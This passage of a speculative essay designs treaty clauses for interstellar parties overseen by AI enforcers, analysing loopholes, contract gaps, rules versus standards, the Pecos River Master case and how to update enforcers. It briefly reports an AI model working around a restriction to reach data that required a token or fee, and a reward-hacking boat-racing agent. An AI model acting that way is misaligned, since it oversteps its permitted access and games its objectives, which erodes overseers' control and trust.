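> (d) *Date and unit.* The enforcer shall measure a loss against the holding's condition immediately before the encroachment began, and add any loss under (b). It shall state the loss as mass, composition, temperature and structure. The party responsible shall restore that condition or supply equivalent matter and energy. If it repays late, it also owes simple interest at a rate set by the division, capped at the amount of the original debt.
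>
> (e) *Register.* Each party may register places and objects up to the same total mass. The enforcer shall record their condition in detail. If a registered place or object cannot be restored, the party responsible owes a multiple of the mass and energy of what was lost. The division shall set the same multiple for all parties.

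## Evasion, gaps and unforeseen cases

The nine clauses deal with nine separate problems, and a party that wanted to cheat would look for places where they don't fit together. Cut down to a page, they amount to this:

Under the short text, the enforcer acts only to prevent, stop or repair encroachment, and ignores what any party values. Each party holds its listed stars and planets, the smaller bodies they bind by gravity, and a zone one light-year in radius around each star. The parties share the loose matter outside these zones by percentage. Nobody may put an object into another's holding, or take or move anything there, without the holder's consent. Nobody may send another holding more heat, radiation, gas, dust or other diffuse effect than its allowance, though a star's natural output is exempt. Nobody may exceed the caps on accidents, or run experiments that might start a runaway reaction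 and go beyond what occurs in nature. Replicators may travel only under licence, and their sender is responsible for their descendants. Nobody may use signals to hijack another's machines, though ideas may spread freely. An encroacher must restore what it damaged or supply equivalent matter and energy, but a fall in worth doesn't count as damage.

Clause 2 assigns small bodies to the star that binds them, but no star binds a ship in flight between two systems. On a strict reading, A's ship might be loose matter that anyone could collect. The clause therefore needs another sentence saying that a craft belongs to its owner wherever it goes.

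### Many small effects

A could evade clause 4 by splitting itself into many parties. The clause gives each party a quota of radio noise, say 40 units at B's observatory. If A becomes a thousand parties, each can send 40 units, and B receives 40,000, though its guaranteed limit is 200. The rule against acting in concert doesn't prevent this, because no member of the group exceeds its own quota. Clause 4 should instead assign the quota to the holding as it stood on signing day, so that a thousand owners of one star share one quota.

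A can also stay just under several different limits at once. A forest might survive 90% of the permitted ultraviolet light, acid gas or fine dust, but die if all three arrive together. American workplace rules handle mixtures of chemicals in the air by adding up the fraction of each limit that the mixture uses:

x₁/L₁ + x₂/L₂ + x₃/L₃ ≤ 1

Here x is the amount of each substance and L is its limit. A's mixture scores 2.7. The division would have to list which effects to add together, since some don't combine. Radio noise, for example, doesn't hurt trees. It should also total the risks of accidents, since otherwise A could split one dangerous project into a thousand that each just meet the cap.

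> **Amendment 1.** Each holding, as it stood on signing day, has one set of allowances and risk caps. These cover all activity there and are not divided, however many parties later own the holding. Where the division lists several effects that damage the same thing, the fractions used of their limits may not add up to more than one.

### A hired attacker

A could also pay a third party, C, to burn B's forests. Under the present text, C would have encroached but A would not. The attribution test in Clause 4(c) removes A's payment but holds C's behaviour fixed, so C still burns the forests and the test does not attribute the burning to A. C may also own only a ship and an asteroid that A gave it last century, which would not be enough to restore B's forests.

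A ban on helping C in any way would go too far, because A might sell C an ordinary ship without knowing what C planned. It is safer to look for a payment or order tied to the act itself, and to make anyone who sets up a new party liable for its debts for a while.

This won't catch everyone. An enforcer can see a shipment of metal, but under Clause 8 it doesn't read messages, so A could pay C with a mathematical discovery sent in a message. A may also persuade C that B's forests are wicked. Such persuasion has to stay lawful, because otherwise the enforcer would again have to judge what people preach.

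> **Amendment 2.** A party is responsible for an act it ordered, or paid for on condition that the act took place. A party that hands matter or machines to a newly founded party is liable for the new party's debts, up to the amount it handed over, for a period the division sets.

### A feint at the border

A might try to provoke B into committing the first violation by sending a fleet towards B's zone at 90% of the speed of light, planning to swerve away at the last moment. A ship braking at one g from that speed needs about 1.25 light-years to stop, so B can't safely wait until the fleet reaches the edge of its zone to see what it does. If B fires while the ships are still in common space, it destroys A's property before A has broken any rule.

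How much A gains by provoking B into a violation depends on the penalty. If B lost its protection after a first violation, A could then lawfully take B's planets. If B just had to repair the damage, A would only get a replacement for the fleet it sacrificed.

The enforcer also needs a rule for the feint itself, which it can base on the ships' course but not on A's intentions. The rule could require every ship to stay on a path that would keep it out of the zone for another year if its engines failed. A fleet heading straight for B at 90% of light speed would then break the rule 0.9 light-years before it reached the zone. Light from the breach would reach B's star about 77 days before the fleet, compared with 41 days if the violation began at the zone's edge.

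In a cruder provocation, A could exploit Clause 3(a) by dumping a machine on B's moon and waiting for B to clear it away. The machine would still be A's property, so B would encroach by moving it.

> **Amendment 3.** Outside the zones, a craft must follow a course that would keep it out of every zone for at least a year if its engines failed, unless it has permission to enter. Only enforcers may use force there. Inside its own zone, a holder may remove or destroy any object that has no right to be there. A party that encroaches owes repairs but keeps its own rights.

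### A departure that takes 600 million years

Clause 2(e) protects craft that are in B's zone because the stars have drifted. They may "leave by a safe route", but the clause sets no deadline. A could park ten thousand factory ships in the path of B's zone, wait for it to arrive and then leave at one metre per second. Crossing the whole zone at that speed takes 600 million years. A could similarly exploit an ordinary transit permit by circling B's star forever.

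The law of the sea also requires a passing ship to be expeditious, but people can argue about that word, so the enforcer needs a time limit in years. A craft moving at 1% of light speed can leave the zone from any point inside it within 100 years, so a limit of 200 years also gives it time to speed up.

> **Amendment 4.** Permission to pass through a zone must state a route and a deadline. If drift carries a craft into a zone and the craft is not bound to its own star, it must leave within 200 years. After its deadline, a craft counts as an object in the zone without consent, however its owner describes the journey.

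### Why no text covers everything

A fifth evasion would probably turn up soon. AI agents already get around much simpler rules, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

A and B would like to have what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes in advance what follows from every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons why nobody can routinely write one. People fail to think of some cases and decide that others aren't worth the trouble of drafting. Some facts matter but no judge could verify them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a third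 party fill it.

A party may also leave a gap on purpose, because asking for a clause about a physical effect that only it has discovered would reveal the discovery.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same problem when they write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour, and they call errors in these functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle collecting points without finishing the race. Economists have also shown that strong incentives on things that are easy to measure draw effort away from things that aren't, as when a school pays teachers by test scores. If the enforcer is strict about heat, A has more reason to look for harms that no instrument records.

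Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom add unwritten terms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot rewarded for moving boxes ignores a vase in its path. A human worker with the same contract walks around it, because the unwritten terms cover breaking things. They conclude that AI systems will need to be able to read such norms too. They don't recommend building in a fixed set of values, since the right action depends on the situation. The boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred.

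This is good advice for a robot in an office, which can find out what the people around it would condemn. It doesn't work for the enforcer, because A and B may share no customs. If B thinks the vase is sacred and A thinks it is clutter, Clause 1 forbids the enforcer to choose between their views.

### Rules, standards and commands made to order

The drafters could leave room for judgement by using broader words. "No driving above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, whereas "no driving at an excessive speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by whether someone decides what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) keeps this separate from how detailed the law is, so a rule can be simple or very complicated.

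The choice then depends largely on cost. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work every time somebody has to predict or apply them. In a simplified version, if a rule costs D to draft and r to apply, and a standard costs s to apply, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

n = D / (s − r)

Suppose drafting a limit on radio noise takes as much work as the limit saves over a million separate rulings. With 100 billion systems, it would save more work than it took to draft almost at once. A standard makes more sense for something that may happen only once, such as the discovery of a new force. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which matters a great deal when getting B's opinion takes 8.4 years.

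Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, think that AI will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a broad goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands", which they call micro-directives. If the division only prohibited harming a neighbour unreasonably, A could ask its enforcer whether it may tilt a mirror, and the enforcer could reply that it may, by up to 0.3 degrees. A would get the flexibility of a standard and the certainty of a rule, without having to wait for B.

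To turn "unreasonably" into a figure such as 0.3 degrees, the enforcer has to decide how much B's forests matter compared with A's mirror, and A sees only the result. The figure might be 0.1 degrees next year, and a party that needs a thousand years to build a sphere can't plan around that. On Earth, people can appeal against a bad ruling or replace the judge, but nobody can overrule an unbeatable enforcer. Predictability therefore deserves more weight here than in ordinary law, even though a rigid text will sometimes permit things that nearly everyone would have forbidden.

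Micro-directives are still useful for the narrower job of applying a limit that the division has already set in watts. A's enforcer can convert the limit into instructions for each mirror, and B's enforcer can repeat the calculation from the same data to check for errors.

The enforcers should also avoid building up local case law. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen 2014) describes several areas in which the US Supreme Court has told lower courts not to turn its standards into subsidiary rules. Higher courts can correct lower courts. Without such correction, a million years of local rules could leave A's system and B's under different laws.

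### The River Master of the Pecos

A real official on the Pecos River already does something close to the enforcer's job. The river flows from New Mexico into Texas, and its flow is so irregular that the states' 1949 compact sets no fixed amount for Texas. Instead, New Mexico must not deplete the river "by man's activities" below what Texas would have received under the conditions of 1947. The compact's "inflow-outflow method" uses the amount of water in the river in New Mexico to calculate how much must reach the state line.

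In 1987 the Supreme Court found that New Mexico was letting too little water through to Texas, as its opinion in *Texas v. New Mexico* (2020) recounts. It decided to appoint a neutral River Master because of the states' "natural propensity" to disagree. Neil Grigg took the job in 1988 and still held it in 2020. Each year the River Master uses a Manual approved by the Court to calculate what New Mexico owes, compares that with what arrived, and offsets any shortfall with earlier surpluses.

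In the autumn of 2014, a tropical storm filled Texas's reservoir near the border. Texas asked New Mexico to hold back its share of the water, and New Mexico stored it in a federal reservoir. By the time Texas received the water, about 21,000 acre-feet had evaporated, or nearly seven billion gallons according to SCOTUSblog. New Mexico wanted credit for the evaporated water.

The Manual had a provision for this. If New Mexico stores part of Texas's allocation at Texas's request, New Mexico's obligation falls by the amount of water the reservoir loses. But Texas argued that the floodwater wasn't part of its allocation, that "stored" meant keeping water long-term for use, and that its request had lapsed in March 2015.

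The states spent years trying to settle the matter. They were still negotiating when the River Master's deadline passed in July 2015, so he left the question open in his report, and neither state objected. When the talks failed, he applied the Manual and gave New Mexico its credit, except for losses before 1 March 2015. He divided those equally because releasing the water before then would have been dangerous in both states. In December 2020, six years after the storm, the Court upheld his decision.

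The text therefore settled most of the dispute, and the official resolved the rest by splitting the loss evenly. That was sensible for a loss caused by a storm, and it required no opinion about whose farms mattered more. The states could also wait six years, because New Mexico could receive its credit at any time.

The River Master also amended the Manual. The majority didn't rule on whether he could, but Justice Alito, dissenting in part, wrote that he had no authority to change the deadlines in the Supreme Court's decree. Alito also thought the majority had ignored the federal agency that decided to store and release the water. The Court can settle such complaints about the River Master, but the enforcer would have no court above it, so it must never be able to edit its own instructions.

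### Allowed, forbidden or frozen

Suppose A discovers a particle that passes harmlessly through rock and forests but scrambles quantum memories, which the division doesn't list as protected equipment. Until the parties agree on a limit, some default has to apply. Economists who study incomplete contracts treat the default as a question of who has the right to decide cases the contract doesn't cover, because that determines who has to pay whom for a change.

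| Default for an unlisted effect | Who decides for now | Who has to seek a bargain | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | A | B | A searches for harms that nobody has listed |
| Forbidden | Everyone the effect reaches | A | One refusal among ten million parties can stop an invention |
| Frozen at its present level | Nobody | Whoever wants a change | A rushes to raise the level before anyone measures it |

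The short text already allows A's particle, since anything it doesn't define as encroachment is lawful. This default rewards secrecy, but forbidding every unlisted effect would be worse, because almost any new technology has an unlisted effect and B could block A's science by refusing to answer.

Freezing is the best of the three for most effects. A may continue at the level an enforcer first measures for the particle in B's holding, but may not exceed it. The enforcer should use standard instruments, so that B gains nothing from a better detector.

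A would still have a reason to rush, and the remedy is to penalize secrecy. A could owe half the resources needed to repair B's memories if it tells its enforcer about the particle before using it, and all of them if it doesn't. The half is as arbitrary as the River Master's split, and A might use disclosure to reduce what it owes for the damage a new weapon does. The reduction would be small, though, because most weapons heat, break or move things, and A already owes the full amount for those changes.

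A freeze is too weak for an effect that could spread on its own, because by the time anyone measured it, A could no longer hold it at any level. The ban in Clause 5(c) therefore has to cover such effects whether or not anyone has listed them.

### Updating enforcers light-years apart

The parties will eventually want a permanent limit on the particle, and every enforcer will need the same one. Clause 8(e) deals with forged updates, but someone could also gain control of the update process lawfully. The times below are for a region 1,000 light-years in radius and assume that proposals and orders are sent from its centre.

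| Method | Time needed | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | Mistakes last forever |
| Orders from one authority | 1,000 years | Whoever controls the authority controls every enforcer |
| Majority vote | 3,000 years | A majority can vote itself a minority's rights |
| Unanimous vote | 3,000 years | Almost nothing passes |
| Agreement between two neighbours | 8.4 years for A and B | It can't bind anyone else |

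If a proposal needed unanimous approval from ten million parties, and each was 99.9999% likely to agree, it would pass only about once in 22,000 attempts. Giving the powerful more weight in a vote has a different problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, objects to letting a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decide which ways of training AI are acceptable. It argues that such an agreement only gives the parties a way to use force, whereas real agreements limit what they can bargain over.

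That objection is a reason to restrict what a vote can change. Loosening an existing limit exposes B and tightening it restricts A, so any change takes something from somebody. A vote should therefore set limits only on unlisted effects, and the same limit should apply to everyone. All other changes would bind only the parties that consent to them. The drawback is that an obsolete limit survives wherever one neighbour refuses to give it up.

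Counting one vote for each holding as it stood on signing day prevents A from splitting into a thousand voters. A could still buy holdings for their votes, and a rule against this would require the enforcer to go back to limiting how much a party may own.

Enforcers can't wait 3,000 years for a vote when they learn of a new danger. Forethought expects few such warnings, because most of the science should be finished before expansion begins. When a warning arrives, each enforcer can check the physics itself and apply Clause 5(c) without permission. A drawback is that the warning would also give every enforcer instructions for creating the danger. Forethought also notes that settlements will eventually be too far away to receive messages from the centre. They would have to keep the last version of the rules they received, but by then nothing they did could reach the centre either.

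Using different designs of enforcer would make capture harder, because identical enforcers share every bug. Forethought sees a trade-off, because more designs mean a higher chance that one of them is flawed, and one rogue system might be enough to destroy everything within its reach. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design everywhere, the chance that every guard fails is 1%. With ten designs that each guard a tenth of the systems, the chance that all of them fail is negligible, which gives better protection against theft, but the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, which makes vacuum decay more likely.

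Putting three designs in every system avoids much of this trade-off. If two must agree before acting, a flaw is fatal only when two designs have it, which has about a 0.03% chance. This assumes that the flaws are independent, but designers who learned from the same textbooks may well make the same mistakes.

Enforcers with different designs may also disagree about what the text means, a drawback that Forethought doesn't discuss. Disagreement is less likely over numerical limits than over words such as "unreasonable". If the enforcers still disagree about a gap, they can apply the freeze in the meantime.

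No published source contains the four amendments or the following clause, though the clause borrows from Forethought's proposals and the River Master's practice.

> **Clause 10 (gaps and updates).**
>
> (a) *Unlisted effects.* If the division does not list an effect, a party shall tell its enforcer about it before using it at a level that standard instruments in another holding could measure. Once an enforcer measures the effect there, the party may not increase it until the holder consents or a limit starts under (d). A party that disclosed the effect owes half the repairs for damage done before news of the measurement arrives, and a party that hid it owes all of them.
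>
> (b) *Runaway effects.* Clause 5(c) applies to any effect that could spread on its own, whether or not the division lists it.
>
> (c) *Directives.* An enforcer may turn the division's limits into instructions for a particular case if another enforcer could reproduce those instructions from the same data. It may not set limits, treat its past decisions as rules or amend this text.
>
> (d) *Updates.* Three quarters of the parties may set a limit on an unlisted effect, with one vote for each holding as it stood on signing day. The limit must be the same for every party and start only after news of it has had time to reach them all. Any other change binds only the parties that consent to it.
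>
> (e) *Designs.* Every system shall have enforcers of the same three designs. Two must agree before they use force, but any one may pause an activity under Clause 5(c). If they disagree about an unlisted effect, the effect stays frozen.
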